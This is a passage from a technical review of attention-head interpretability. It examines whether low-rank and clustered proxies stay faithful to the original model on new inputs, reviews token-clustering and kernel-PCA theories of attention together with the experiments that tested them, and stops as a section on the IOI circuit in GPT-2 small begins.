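The errors indicate that the proxies preserved whether the bracket depth was odd or even but represented the exact depth less precisely. On short strings with unseen structures, they tended to attend to an earlier position than the original did, usually an even number of positions away. Each bracket changes the depth by one, so positions an even distance apart have depths that are both odd or both even. This alternation between odd and even was one of the strongest signals in the keys and queries.

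Clustering can also remove position information. In "( ) [", both opening brackets have depth 1, and the model has to prefer the later one. If their keys fall into the same cluster, both get the same centre and the same score, so the head attends to them equally. Pairing clusters by distance would not reveal this problem. For a query of (1, 0), the key (1, 0) is closer than the key (3, 0), but the head's dot product gives (3, 0) a higher score.

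Friedman and colleagues compared the original model's errors at greater depths with those of a proxy that kept eight directions. Within the training range, both models erred by attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. But the proxy did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. An analyst studying the proxy could therefore explain many of the original's mistakes within the training range and still underestimate how well the original handles new depths.

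### One-hot attention at greater depths

One-hot attention was faithful to the original model on the first three test sets, but on deeper strings it was slightly more accurate. Its advantage was greatest at high depths and where the original gave its largest weight to the right bracket. The original's errors in such cases came from the attention it also gave to other tokens.

Softmax makes this kind of dilution likely. Suppose the correct bracket's score is 5 higher than every other token's. Its weight is 0.88 with 20 other tokens but only 0.23 with 500. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) shows that in models with a finite vocabulary, attention must spread out as the input grows. A smaller difference between scores also dilutes attention. If the difference falls from 5 to 3, the weight with 20 other tokens falls from 0.88 to 0.50. In Friedman and colleagues' plots,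 the keys and queries for unfamiliar depths were less clearly separated, which suggests that the score differences shrink too.

The result is also relevant to the debate over whether attention explains a model's behavior. The location of the largest attention weight usually predicted whether the model would be right, but became unreliable at greater depths. The full attention map could still explain those errors, since it includes the weight on other tokens that one-hot attention discards.

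### Predicting the next character of a program

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger models to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep. These models had four layers, each with four heads of dimension 64. They simplified one head at a time with SVD and compared the simplified model with the original, mainly on characters that the original predicted correctly, where any disagreement was a new error.

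The proxies agreed with the originals more often on new Java functions than on JavaScript, PHP or Go, which the models had not seen in training. The gap was statistically significant for every number of directions tested (p ≤ 0.005), although the test compared only three training runs.

Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in human-written code, other context helps predict the bracket type, so a less precise head does less damage. An additional experiment fits this explanation. When they looked only at closing brackets, agreement fell on deeper functions, and the gap grew somewhat when they randomly reassigned the bracket types and added more types.

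The gap between Java and the other languages also varied with the type of character. It was larger for closing brackets and for words that had already appeared in the function, and smaller for whitespace and Java's reserved words, which may depend more on nearby characters.

One head was especially important for repeated words. Reducing its keys and queries to 16 directions lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unseen language. Its attention maps looked like those of an induction head. That resemblance is weak evidence on its own, but the intervention's damage to repeated words is also what we would expect if the head helps copy names. To copy a name, the head must also pick one match from many candidates, and Amsel and colleagues showed that low-rank heads can be inadequate for this task.

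New inputs don't always produce a gap. In the synthetic task SCAN, a model translates instructions such as "turn thrice" into a series of commands. The researchers tested new combinations with the verb "jump", which appeared in the training data only as an isolated word. The original model was about 99% accurate, and the proxies showed no visible gap. Earlier work had found that models which generalise well represent "jump" much like other verbs, so directions fitted to familiar verbs would suit it too. The proxies did show a small but consistent gap on sequences longer than those in training, where the original was about 60% accurate.

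### Why variance is a poor guide to use

As the permutation example showed, a head's output can depend on directions that SVD discards because they are small. A model can also depend on a direction that is rarely active. For example, suppose that each vector has two coordinates. The first is 1 or −1 equally often. The second is 0 except on one input in a hundred, where it is 1 and determines the model's answer. The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the sum of squares, so a rank-one proxy keeps it and drops the second.

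On familiar inputs, this proxy can be right 99% of the time. If half of the new inputs have a second coordinate of 1, the proxy loses the deciding information for half of them. The model and the proxy are unchanged, but more of the inputs now have a component along the direction that the proxy lacks.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found a similar imbalance in simple feed-forward networks trained to report two independent properties of each input, an easy one that a linear rule could detect and a hard one that required a nonlinear rule. The networks learned both properties perfectly, but in the example that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Representation biases*, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%.

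With only the first two principal components, one network still identified the easy property perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better. Rarity had a similar effect. Properties present in 10% of the training data accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, even though the network learned both.

The network used its representation of the hard property despite that representation's low variance. Adding a vector in the right direction could reverse the network's answer about the hard property without changing its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy property.

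Friedman and colleagues cite this work as a possible explanation for their results, but they did not identify the weak features their proxies missed. The weak features also vary by model and layer. In transformers trained to classify bracket strings, a simple property of one bracket accounted for the most variance near the output, while nesting depth accounted for the most at the end of the encoder, the part of the model that processes the input.

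A matrix can also look more complex than its task requires. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) studies linear maps called lenses, which translate a middle layer's vectors so that researchers can read predictions from them. In GPT-2 Small, the best rank-64 approximation of what one lens had learned retained only 59% of the sum of squares, and using it increased the error at the final layer by 54%. But a lens trained at rank 64 had an error within 7% of the original's, so the task didn't require all the directions the original used. Linformer's good results are likewise weak evidence about RoBERTa, because a model trained with a low-rank constraint can perform well even if a model trained without one uses many directions.

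### Would wider data close the gap?

The proxies may have failed only because Friedman and colleagues fitted them to a narrow set of inputs. They consider this possibility and expect wider data to help in some cases, but they did not test this. For example, clusters fitted to deeply nested strings could include centres for depths that the original sample lacked.

Their results on unseen structures are harder to explain this way. They also tested the proxies on new strings from the training distribution, almost all of which had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those on the long strings with unseen structures. So the proxies were unfaithful even on strings from the same distribution as the 1,000 they were based on, and basing them on a wider range of inputs would not obviously fix this. For these strings, the gap seems to be between easy and hard inputs, and the label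 "out-of-distribution" is misleading. The tests on greater depths and unseen programming languages do involve a change in distribution.

Wider data only partly fixes the problem in the two-coordinate example. If we refit the SVD to inputs whose second coordinate is 1 half of the time, that coordinate's share of the sum of squares rises from 1% to 33%. An analyst who keeps enough directions to reach 90% of the sum would now include it, but one who always keeps a single direction would still drop it. If the coordinate were never larger than 0.1, its share would stay below 1% however often it was active, even if a later layer multiplied it by ten.

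In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested refitting with a different kind of proxy: sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which approximate a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In one experiment on GPT-2 Small, they trained a dictionary on ordinary inputs and then adapted it to prompts designed to make language models state falsehoods.

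One test measured the distance between the space covered by the dictionary's main directions and the space in which the new internal vectors were largest. A second, causal test removed the 32 dictionary features most important to each prediction and measured how far the model's score for that prediction fell. A larger fall means the dictionary had identified features the prediction depended on.

| Dictionary | Distance from the new inputs' space | Effect of removing features |
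|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Rotated into the new space | 0 | 0.44 |
| Individual directions refitted | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |

Rotating the dictionary closed the geometric gap completely but made its features worse causal explanations. Refitting the individual directions improved the explanations even though most of the gap remained, and doing both worked best. Wider data can therefore improve a proxy, but matching the space the new inputs occupy is not enough.

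PCA fitted to the new prompts gave mixed results. Removing its top components had a larger effect than removing the original dictionary's features (0.91 compared with 0.74), but replacing the internal vectors with PCA's reconstructions also changed the model's prediction loss more than using the dictionary's did (0.081 compared with 0.047). Lim and colleagues also tested their full method on Llama-3.1-8B, where it improved the causal score only from 0.789 to 0.794. These experiments concern dictionaries rather than a head's keys and queries, so they test the general reply but not Friedman and colleagues' exact proxies.

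### Evidence from larger language models

Friedman and colleagues tested only small models, with at most six layers, and simplified one component at a time. They note that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps. Nobody seems to have repeated their full comparison on the keys and queries of a large language model, but engineers have run related tests to make such models faster or reduce their memory use.

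Larger models do have low-rank structure. *Efficient Low Rank Attention for Long-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the singular values of queries and keys in Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama-3-8B fall quickly on Wikipedia text. It is harder to establish whether directions fitted to one set of texts preserve the model's behaviour on others.

The best evidence that low-rank proxies can work on new inputs comes from *Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024), the method for speeding up attention whose PCA results appeared earlier. Loki uses a few principal components of the keys to choose the most relevant tokens, then computes attention to those tokens with the full keys. It performed similarly with components fitted to Wikipedia articles, web pages or books. All three are English text, so this is a milder test than a new programming language would be. Loki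 also avoids some of the errors that a fully low-rank head would make, because it computes the final scores with full keys.

Even so, Loki's results for Llama-3-8B show that an average over ordinary text can hide a loss. In the table, each head attends to half of the tokens, which it chooses using a varying number of its 128 dimensions.

| Dimensions used | Perplexity | Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | Science questions (ARC) | Maths problems (GSM8K) |
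|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 5.570 | 79.2 | 53.2 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 5.570 | 78.8 | 54.0 | 48.9 |
| 32 | 5.575 | 77.4 | 49.2 | 47.2 |
| 16 | 5.588 | 74.8 | 43.9 | 40.4 |

Reducing the dimensions from 64 to 16 raised perplexity by only 0.3% but lowered the maths score by more than eight points. Most tokens in ordinary text may be easy to predict without the discarded dimensions, while a single wrong step can ruin the solution to a maths problem.

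Singhania and colleagues also found a case where Loki's fitted directions worked badly. Many language models encode position by rotating each key and query through an angle that depends on its place in the text. In Llama-3-8B, with a quarter of the tokens and a quarter of the dimensions, perplexity was much worse with PCA on the rotated keys (11.4) than with PCA on the keys before rotation (5.7). The researchers suggest that PCA on rotated keys may capture patterns tied to specific positions in the sample.

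Other compression methods depend modestly on the data used to fit them. *RACE* (2026) improved performance by up to 5.4% when it fitted its compression to the task's own dataset instead of general web text. *Eigen Attention* (2024) found similar scores on tasks without worked examples whether it fitted MPT-7B's keys and values to web pages or to instructions. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) replaced half of a model's keys with linear predictions. With predictors fitted to psychology material, the model kept about 92% of its original accuracy on maths benchmarks.

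These results suggest that a change of subject often does limited damage in large models. But benchmark accuracy is a weaker test of faithfulness than agreement with the original model. A compressed model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others has the same accuracy, although it behaves differently on at least twenty questions. Those differences matter to anyone using the compressed model to explain the original, though they may not matter to someone who only wants a model that is less expensive to run.

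An average over tasks can also hide losses concentrated in a few of them. *EarlySelectKV* (2026) used low-rank approximations of the weights that produce queries in Mistral-7B to choose which tokens to read. Reducing the rank to 64 lowered the average score on a set of long-text tasks only from 41.96 to 41.32 (it was 41.82 at rank 128). The loss was greater on tasks that require finding a particular passage, which, like copying a repeated name in a program, depend on locating a specific item.

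Researchers can choose features by testing their causal role instead of choosing directions by variance. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on tasks that included symbol manipulation, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, methods based on features with a known causal role predicted this better than methods that ignored causal role. However, predicting whether an answer will be correct is easier than reproducing the model's full behaviour.

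## Token clusters and kernel PCA: fixed-kernel theories checked against trained models

Friedman and colleagues chose their own similarity measures and applied them to a trained model's vectors. Fixed kernels also appear in mathematical theories of attention. Researchers have tested two of these theories on trained transformers, one in which attention gathers tokens into clusters and one in which it performs a form of principal component analysis.

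### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles that move as they pass through the layers. Layer normalisation gives every token's vector roughly the same length, so they place all the tokens on a sphere of radius 1. They also replace the layer number with continuous time t. Each token then moves according to

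dxᵢ/dt = P(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ), with aᵢⱼ = exp(β Qxᵢ·Kxⱼ) / Σₘ exp(β Qxᵢ·Kxₘ)

Q and K are the query and key matrices, and V combines the value and output matrices. P keeps the token on the sphere by removing the part of the motion that would change its length: P(y) = y − (xᵢ·y)xᵢ. β sets how sharply attention concentrates. At β = 0, each token attends equally to all tokens, and at large β it attends almost entirely to the one with the highest score.

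For most of their results, Geshkovski and colleagues set Q, K and V to the identity matrix at every layer. The kernel is then exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ), so each token attends most to the tokens nearest to it and moves towards the weighted average. This kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite, unlike the kernel in a typical trained head.

The model has a single attention head and no feed-forward blocks, and it sets the learned scaling in layer normalisation to 1. Geshkovski and colleagues support this last simplification by pointing to ALBERT, a version of BERT that reuses the same weights at every layer. In ALBERT XLarge, the learned scaling factors are nearly equal, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008.

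### Two tokens at an angle

With two tokens, we can work out the motion by hand. If the angle between them is θ, their dot product is cos θ, and each token's dot product with itself is 1. The weight each token gives the other is therefore

w = exp(β cos θ) / (exp(β) + exp(β cos θ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(1 − cos θ)))

A token's attention to itself doesn't move it, because P removes that term. Attention to the other token moves it along the surface toward that token at speed w sin θ. Both tokens move this way, so the angle θ between them shrinks at a rate of 2w sin θ.

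At 90 degrees, sin θ is 1 and w is 1/(1 + exp(β)). For β = 1, w is 0.269 and the angle shrinks at about 0.54 radians per unit of time. For β = 9, w is 0.00012 and the rate is about 0.00025. The table also gives the rate at 20 degrees and the time the tokens take to move from 90 degrees apart to 10 degrees apart.

| Sharpness | Rate at 20° | Rate at 90° | Time from 90° to 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 2.9 |
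| β = 9 | 0.25 | 0.00025 | 465 |

Increasing β barely affects tokens that are already close but almost stops distant ones from moving. If one unit of time corresponds to one layer, the distant tokens take about three layers to come together at β = 1 and hundreds at β = 9.

### From a few clusters to one

The same formula describes two equal groups of tokens once each group has merged into a point. Suppose that four tokens form two pairs, with 20 degrees between the members of a pair and about 90 degrees between the pairs. At β = 9, the members of each pair approach each other about a thousand times faster than the pairs do. The tokens would appear to form two stable clusters for hundreds of units of time before eventually merging into one.

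Such temporary groups are called metastable clusters and are common in systems of interacting particles. *Cluster formation for weakly interacting kinetic Langevin dynamics* (2025) describes them as persisting for long periods before the system settles into its final state.

For identity weights on a sphere in three or more dimensions, Geshkovski and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that the tokens eventually gather at a single point for any β. There are exceptional starting positions, such as two tokens exactly opposite each other, which never move because sin 180° is zero. Geshkovski and colleagues also prove that the tokens converge exponentially fast when the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

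They explain the attraction with a quantity called the interaction energy,

E = (1 / 2βn²) Σᵢⱼ exp(β xᵢ·xⱼ)

where n is the number of tokens. The energy is greatest when all the tokens coincide. With identity weights, its rate of change is a sum of the tokens' squared speeds, each multiplied by a positive number, so it can never fall. This prediction is easy to test because a researcher can calculate E at every layer of a real model.

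Geshkovski and colleagues acknowledge that real transformers don't collapse all of a prompt's tokens into one point, which would make them useless. They argue that a real transformer has too few layers to get beyond the metastable phase. In simulations, tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then merged pair by pair much more slowly.

They also looked for clusters in the trained ALBERT XLarge. They plotted the dot products between all pairs of tokens at different layers, using one randomly chosen Wikipedia paragraph. More and more pairs had dot products near 1 as the text passed through the model's 24 layers, and the trend continued when they ran the same layer up to 48 times. This agrees with the theory, but they had no untrained model for comparison, so the plots cannot show whether training contributed to the clustering.

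### How the value matrix changes the outcome

If V is minus the identity, every velocity changes sign. Two tokens then move apart at 2w sin θ until they are on opposite sides of the sphere, and the energy falls. With either sign of V, most of each token's attention weight is on its nearest neighbours, so the same attention map could come from a model that pulls tokens together or one that pushes them apart.

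*The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same four mathematicians, covers a wider range of value matrices. Its model uses the same weights at every layer but leaves out normalisation, so the tokens can move anywhere in space. Their vectors usually grow without limit, so the researchers rescale them to cancel this growth and see a pattern.

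| Value matrix V | Where the tokens end up |
|---|---|
| Identity | For almost all starting positions, at the corners of a convex shape with flat sides |
| One largest eigenvalue, which is positive | On at most three parallel planes (hyperplanes) |
| Largest eigenvalue repeated | At the corners of such a shape in some directions, and spread along a subspace in the others |
| Minus the identity | At the origin, without rescaling |

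Each result also requires conditions on the queries and keys. The second row is the most relevant to trained models, because Geshkovski and colleagues report that learned value matrices can have a single, positive largest eigenvalue. But two tokens on the same plane agree in only one direction and can be far apart in all the others, so grouping vectors by Euclidean distance might reveal no clusters.

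The last row has no normalisation, which is why its result differs from the one on the sphere, where minus the identity pushes tokens apart. Two opposite tokens, x and −x, each attend mostly to themselves, so with V = −1 each subtracts a fraction of its own vector. Without normalisation, both shrink to the origin. On the sphere, their lengths are fixed, so they stay opposite each other.

The earlier paper also considers the case where each token is a single number. It proves that if the value weight and the product of the query and key weights are both positive, the attention map approaches a matrix of zeros and ones, except possibly in one row. For almost all starting positions, the limiting matrix has rank 1 or 2.

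For example, suppose the tokens are at −1, 0.5 and 2 and all the weights are 1. The tokens at 0.5 and 2 both give their highest score to the token at 2, and both move right. The token at −1 attends mostly to itself and moves left. As the tokens' values grow in magnitude, the differences between the scores grow too, and softmax puts nearly all of each token's attention on one token. The attention map approaches a matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1), which has rank 2.

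This explains low-rank attention more directly than Linformer's theorem, because it describes a process that makes the map low-rank, but it depends on a one-dimensional model with fixed weights. Geshkovski and colleagues note obstacles to a proof in higher dimensions, though their simulations suggest that the result holds there for most starting positions. The model also has the equivalent of skip connections, so its clusters differ from the rank collapse that Dong and colleagues proved for models without them.

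### Weights that vary between layers

The general equation allows Q, K and V to change with time, as they do in most transformers, but the clustering results then no longer follow. Suppose Q and K remain the identity, while V is the identity for ten units of time and minus the identity for the next ten. The second phase exactly reverses the first, so the energy rises and then falls by the same amount, and every token returns to where it started, however many tokens there are.

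Transformers do not cluster their tokens under every choice of weights. As Geshkovski and colleagues mention, earlier work proved that transformers with several heads and feed-forward layers are universal approximators, meaning that with suitable weights they can approximate a very wide class of functions. Some of those functions keep tokens apart. A clustering theorem therefore has to specify which weights it covers, and anyone applying it to a trained model has to check that the model's weights meet its conditions.

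The theorems are still useful as constructions because they give weights that provably make attention sort tokens into groups. Geshkovski and colleagues point out that the resulting motion closely resembles mean-shift, a standard clustering algorithm that repeatedly moves points towards the average of their neighbours. An engineer who wanted a layer to cluster its inputs could start from these weights. Sinkformer instead changes attention itself to fit the mathematics. It rescales the attention map until every row and column sums to 1, which makes the motion a gradient flow, a steady climb or descent on a single quantity like the energy.

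### Tests on GPT-2, ALBERT and BERT

In July 2026, *Part 1* of a series on the online forum LessWrong tested the sphere theory on trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of ALBERT. The prompts included an encyclopedia article, French fiction, Python code and mathematical notation. Because ALBERT repeats one layer, the experimenter could also run it for up to 48 layers, well beyond its usual depth. The post has not been peer reviewed, unlike *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, which appeared in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*.

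One measure was the share of token pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. The experiment also included versions of two of the models, ALBERT-base and GPT-2 Large, with random weights.

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base, usual 12 layers | about 0 | 1.0 by about layer 3 |
| ALBERT-base, run for longer | about 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ALBERT-xlarge, 48 layers | below 0.30 | not tested |
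| GPT-2 Small | 0.87 to 0.97 | not tested |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 to 0.16 | about 0.75 |

In both comparisons, the untrained model clustered more. Untrained ALBERT formed many small groups in its first few layers and then merged them into one, while the trained version kept several groups for longer. *Part 1* concludes that the architecture produces clustering by default and that training counteracts it.

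The comparison is informative, but two untrained models can't support such a broad conclusion. The post attributes the collapse of untrained ALBERT to nearly uniform attention, which makes each layer average all the tokens. Small random weights tend to produce such attention, but larger ones would make it more selective and might give a different result. The experiment therefore shows only how ALBERT behaves with one kind of random starting point. The table has no controls for BERT, the smaller GPT-2 models or ALBERT-xlarge.

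*Part 1* also claims that clusters form in every trained model, which is hard to assess from these measures. Its main clustering method, HDBSCAN, finds dense regions and determines the number of clusters from the data. But *Part 1* set the minimum cluster size to two tokens, so a few unusually similar pairs would count as clusters.

High cosine similarity can also be misleading. Suppose each token's vector has a shared component of length 5 and an individual component of length 1, perpendicular to the shared component and to every other token's individual component. Any two tokens then have a cosine of 25/26, or 0.96, and would count as clustered. Yet subtracting the shared component would reduce their cosine to 0, and a later layer could easily read the individual components. The high figure for GPT-2 Small may reflect a direction that most of its vectors share. Subtracting the average vector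 and repeating the measurement would test this.

There is other evidence that tokens grow more alike in deep transformers. Geshkovski and colleagues cite sixteen papers on this tendency, which goes by names such as oversmoothing and rank collapse. Growing similarity is a weaker finding than the theory's two-phase picture, in which tokens first form distinct groups that later merge.

*Part 1* tried to measure how long clusters last relative to how long they take to form, but does not report the ratios as reliable. Its method counted any long stretch with a steady share of similar pairs as a metastable phase, so a model whose tokens had all merged by layer 3 seemed to have a very long one.

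### A prediction that failed

In the strictest test, the energy fell by more than 0.1% in at least one layer of every trained model, for every prompt and every value of β tested, although it rose overall. The energy can fall only if some tokens move apart, which cannot happen in a model with identity weights.

In untrained ALBERT, the energy rose steadily at β = 0.1 and β = 1, and fell only at high β when the model ran for many layers. In untrained GPT-2 Large, it fell at some layer for most prompts, so a fall in energy is not a sign of learning. GPT-2 uses different weights at each layer, even before training, and the theorem does not cover such models. The post's introduction says that models with random weights generally show a steady rise, but its detailed results support this only for ALBERT.

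The falls in energy don't refute the theorem. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that the energy rises for identity weights. They prove a similar result when the matrix QᵀK is symmetric and equal to V, if the energy also uses that matrix. Trained models don't meet these conditions, and they also have several heads and feed-forward blocks. The test shows that steady attraction describes these models poorly. But it measured similarity with the plain dot product, not with the kernels that the heads had learned, so a head could still pull together tokens that are similar under its own kernel.

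The post suggests that the value matrix V supplies the missing repulsion, and that this repulsion keeps the clusters apart in trained ALBERT. This is plausible because negative eigenvalues of V push tokens apart, but the feed-forward blocks could also separate them. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by changing the negative eigenvalues or switching off the feed-forward blocks, then checking whether the clusters merge.

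*Part 1* also says that its experiments falsify Theorem 6.1 in Geshkovski and colleagues' paper, which it interprets as predicting faster clustering in higher dimensions. In the experiments, ALBERT-xlarge, with vectors of width 2,048, collapsed more slowly than ALBERT-base, with vectors of width 768. But Geshkovski and colleagues describe the theorem as guaranteeing that clustering eventually occurs in three or more dimensions, not how fast it occurs. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the two models have different learned weights.

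### What an untrained model can rule out

Clusters in a trained model are evidence that it has learned to sort its tokens into categories only if they are absent or weaker in a copy with random weights. If they are just as strong in the random copy, we would expect to see them whether or not the trained model had learned any categories. The same reasoning applied to the even key lengths that Lee found in both trained and randomly initialised models.

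A trained model might rely on its token clusters even though randomly initialised models have them too, because training can make use of structure that already exists. To test this, a researcher would have to change the clusters and observe the effect on the predictions, for instance by replacing every token's vector with the centre of its cluster.

Differences between the trained and untrained models are better evidence of learning than the pattern they have in common. In GPT-2 Large, training greatly reduced the proportion of token pairs that were very similar. This is evidence that training changed how the tokens are arranged, but it does not show why, or whether the remaining groups are meaningful.

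Untrained controls can also expose a faulty measurement. *Part 1* tested whether attention heads keep their attention within separate groups of tokens. It rescaled each attention map until its rows and columns all summed to 1, as Sinkformer does, and treated the result as a network of connections. It calculated the network's Fiedler value, which is near 0 if the network almost splits into separate pieces. In GPT-2, every head scored near 0 on every prompt, which would suggest that they all divide tokens into groups, but so did every head in untrained GPT-2 Large.

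This happens because of the causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so the only non-zero entry in its row must be 1. The first column must also sum to 1, so no other token can attend to the first. The same argument then applies to the second token, and so on down the map. The only causal map whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is therefore the identity matrix, in which no token is connected to any other. The rescaling pushes every causal map towards this matrix, whatever the head does.

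In ALBERT, which has no causal mask, all the heads of the untrained control mixed tokens freely, with Fiedler values around 0.97, while some heads of the trained model had low values. This is reasonable evidence that ALBERT learned to direct attention within groups, but it doesn't show that its predictions depend on those groups.

### Attention rewritten as kernel PCA

A second theory identifies attention with kernel PCA, a method statisticians already use. Kernel PCA maps each data point into a much larger space, called a feature space, and applies ordinary PCA there. It does not have to compute the coordinates in that space, because a kernel gives the dot product between any two mapped points.

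In *Unveiling the Hidden Structure of Self-Attention via Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Teo and Nguyen (2024) argue that attention projects queries onto the principal directions of the keys. Their derivation is for a head without a mask.

1. Let κ(x, y) = exp(x·y / √d) be the attention kernel, and let g(x) be the sum of κ(x, kⱼ) over all the keys. For a query, g is the softmax denominator.
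2. Map each key into a feature space where the dot product of two points is κ(x, y) / (g(x) g(y)), and subtract the average of the mapped keys.
3. Find the principal directions. Each one is a weighted sum of the mapped keys. Its coefficients aⱼ form an eigenvector of the Gram matrix, the table of dot products between all pairs of mapped keys after subtracting the average.
4. Map a query into the same space and project it onto one of these directions.

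The projection equals Σⱼ κ(q, kⱼ) vⱼ / g(q), which is the formula for one coordinate of the head's output, provided that the values are

vⱼ = (aⱼ − ā) / g(kⱼ)

where ā is the average coefficient. The algebra is correct, but the condition on the values is very restrictive. If we multiply each value by g(kⱼ) and add the results, the total is always zero. Since g is positive, each coordinate of the values has to be positive for some tokens and negative for others, unless it is zero for all of them. The three-token head at the start had values of 1, 3 and 4. Even without its mask, it could not be performing kernel PCA, although it computes attention in the usual way.

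The required values also depend on every key in the text, because the eigenvectors do. In a transformer, a token's value is W_V xⱼ. In later layers, xⱼ can contain information about other tokens, but the fixed matrix W_V would still have to produce the right eigenvectors for every new text. Teo and Nguyen's theorem relaxes the condition by letting the model learn its values. This recovers ordinary attention but removes the reason for calling the output a projection. The theory then depends on whether training produces values of the required form.

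Teo and Nguyen offered two kinds of evidence that training reaches the values kernel PCA requires, both from ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer trained to classify images. The error of the supposed projection fell during training. They also calculated the coefficients implied by the trained values and checked whether these formed an eigenvector. Multiplying an eigenvector by its matrix scales every entry by the same factor. The factors they calculated for different entries had differences near zero, which they compared with eigenvalues averaging 40.07. They did not prove that training converges to the required values, which they left for future work.

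### What the reproduction found

Sarıtaş and Yıldız (2025), in *A Reproduction Study*, calculated the values that kernel PCA would require for 100 images in every head and layer of ten trained vision transformers, and compared them with the values the models had learned. None of the 114,000 comparisons passed a test for approximate equality.

They then tried more lenient measures. The theory doesn't specify which coordinate of the values should match which principal direction, so they searched for the pairing with the highest cosine similarity. The best result for any of the ten models was 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. This measure would miss the right directions if the values mixed them together, so they also used linear centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that doesn't change when the coordinates are rotated. It never exceeded 0.11.

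For nine language models, the best-pairing cosine ranged from 0.21 to 0.57. Sarıtaş and Yıldız also call these similarities low, which is fair for a theory that requires a match, but the highest is well above any score for the vision models. Part of each score may be due to chance, because searching over pairings raises the similarity even between unrelated vectors. Scores for untrained models would help show how much.

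They also reconsidered the falling error curve. If the principal directions have length 1, the squared error is the squared length of the mapped query minus that of the output. A projection can never be longer than the original vector, so the output should be no longer than the mapped query. In the models they trained, however, the mapped query's squared length was around 0.001, and the output's was roughly a thousand times larger. The difference shrank because the outputs got shorter during training. For example, if the output's squared length falls from 5 to 2 while the mapped query's stays at 0.001, the curve drops steeply, but the output is still far too long to be a projection.

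The original plot made this hard to see. Sarıtaş and Yıldız found from the published code that the plot showed the logarithm of the error without labeling it as such, and that the calculation left out a scaling factor. Without that factor, the mapped queries' squared lengths were as high as e³⁵ even after training.

The third discrepancy was in the eigenvalues. Teo and Nguyen reported a maximum of 648.46, but the largest average that Sarıtaş and Yıldız found in any of the ten models was about 0.0003. Sarıtaş and Yıldız had standardised the keys to avoid numerical problems. Without that step, the largest figure among the models they rechecked was still about 0.001.

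The definitions in Teo and Nguyen's theorem rule out the original numbers in any case. Before subtracting the average, each diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is κ(kⱼ, kⱼ) / g(kⱼ)². The denominator's g(kⱼ) is a sum that includes κ(kⱼ, kⱼ), which is at least 1, so the entry is at most 1. Subtracting the average cannot increase the sum of the diagonal, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. A standard vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches and adds one extra token, so its eigenvalues can sum to at most 197. None could be 648, and 64 of them could average at most about 3.1.

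The second check relied on the size of the eigenvalues. If the true eigenvalues are tiny, the factors for different entries will differ only slightly, even if the coefficients don't form an eigenvector. Sarıtaş and Yıldız demonstrated this by adding random noise to actual eigenvectors. The noisy versions still looked like eigenvectors on the original kind of plot, but dividing the differences by the size of the factors made the errors obvious.

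Another problem with working backwards from the values is that Teo and Nguyen's formula inverts the matrix that subtracts an average, which has no inverse. Adding the same number to every coefficient leaves the result unchanged, so the values cannot determine the coefficients uniquely. Sarıtaş and Yıldız avoided this by calculating the eigenvectors first and then the required values from them. Their projection error is still an approximation, because matching every output coordinate to its direction would take too much computation. The strongest part of their case is the direct comparison of values, which doesn't depend on that approximation.

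Teo and Nguyen also used their theory to design a form of attention that resists corrupted inputs, and they report improvements in image classification, image segmentation and language modelling. Sarıtaş and Yıldız do not dispute that the method works, but suggest that it helps because it adds a low-rank approximation step to ordinary attention. As with Li and colleagues' object detector, an improvement from a redesigned layer is weak evidence about what the original layer computed.

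A related approach builds the desired structure into training. Chen and colleagues (2023) connected attention to kernel SVD, which handles kernels that are not symmetric, and added a term to the training loss that rewards the model for matching the kernel's main singular directions. Sarıtaş and Yıldız point out that Chen and colleagues do not claim that ordinary attention finds those directions. The alignment comes from the added term, and without it kernel SVD is only another way to describe the attention formula.

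## A circuit in GPT-2 small tested by intervention

A language model given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should predict "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical role of the missing name. It has become a standard benchmark for studying how attention heads work together, especially in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Kadem and Zheng describe interpretability research as moving from visualising attention heads to intervening on them. Researchers have done this on IOI with both attention maps and low-rank structure.

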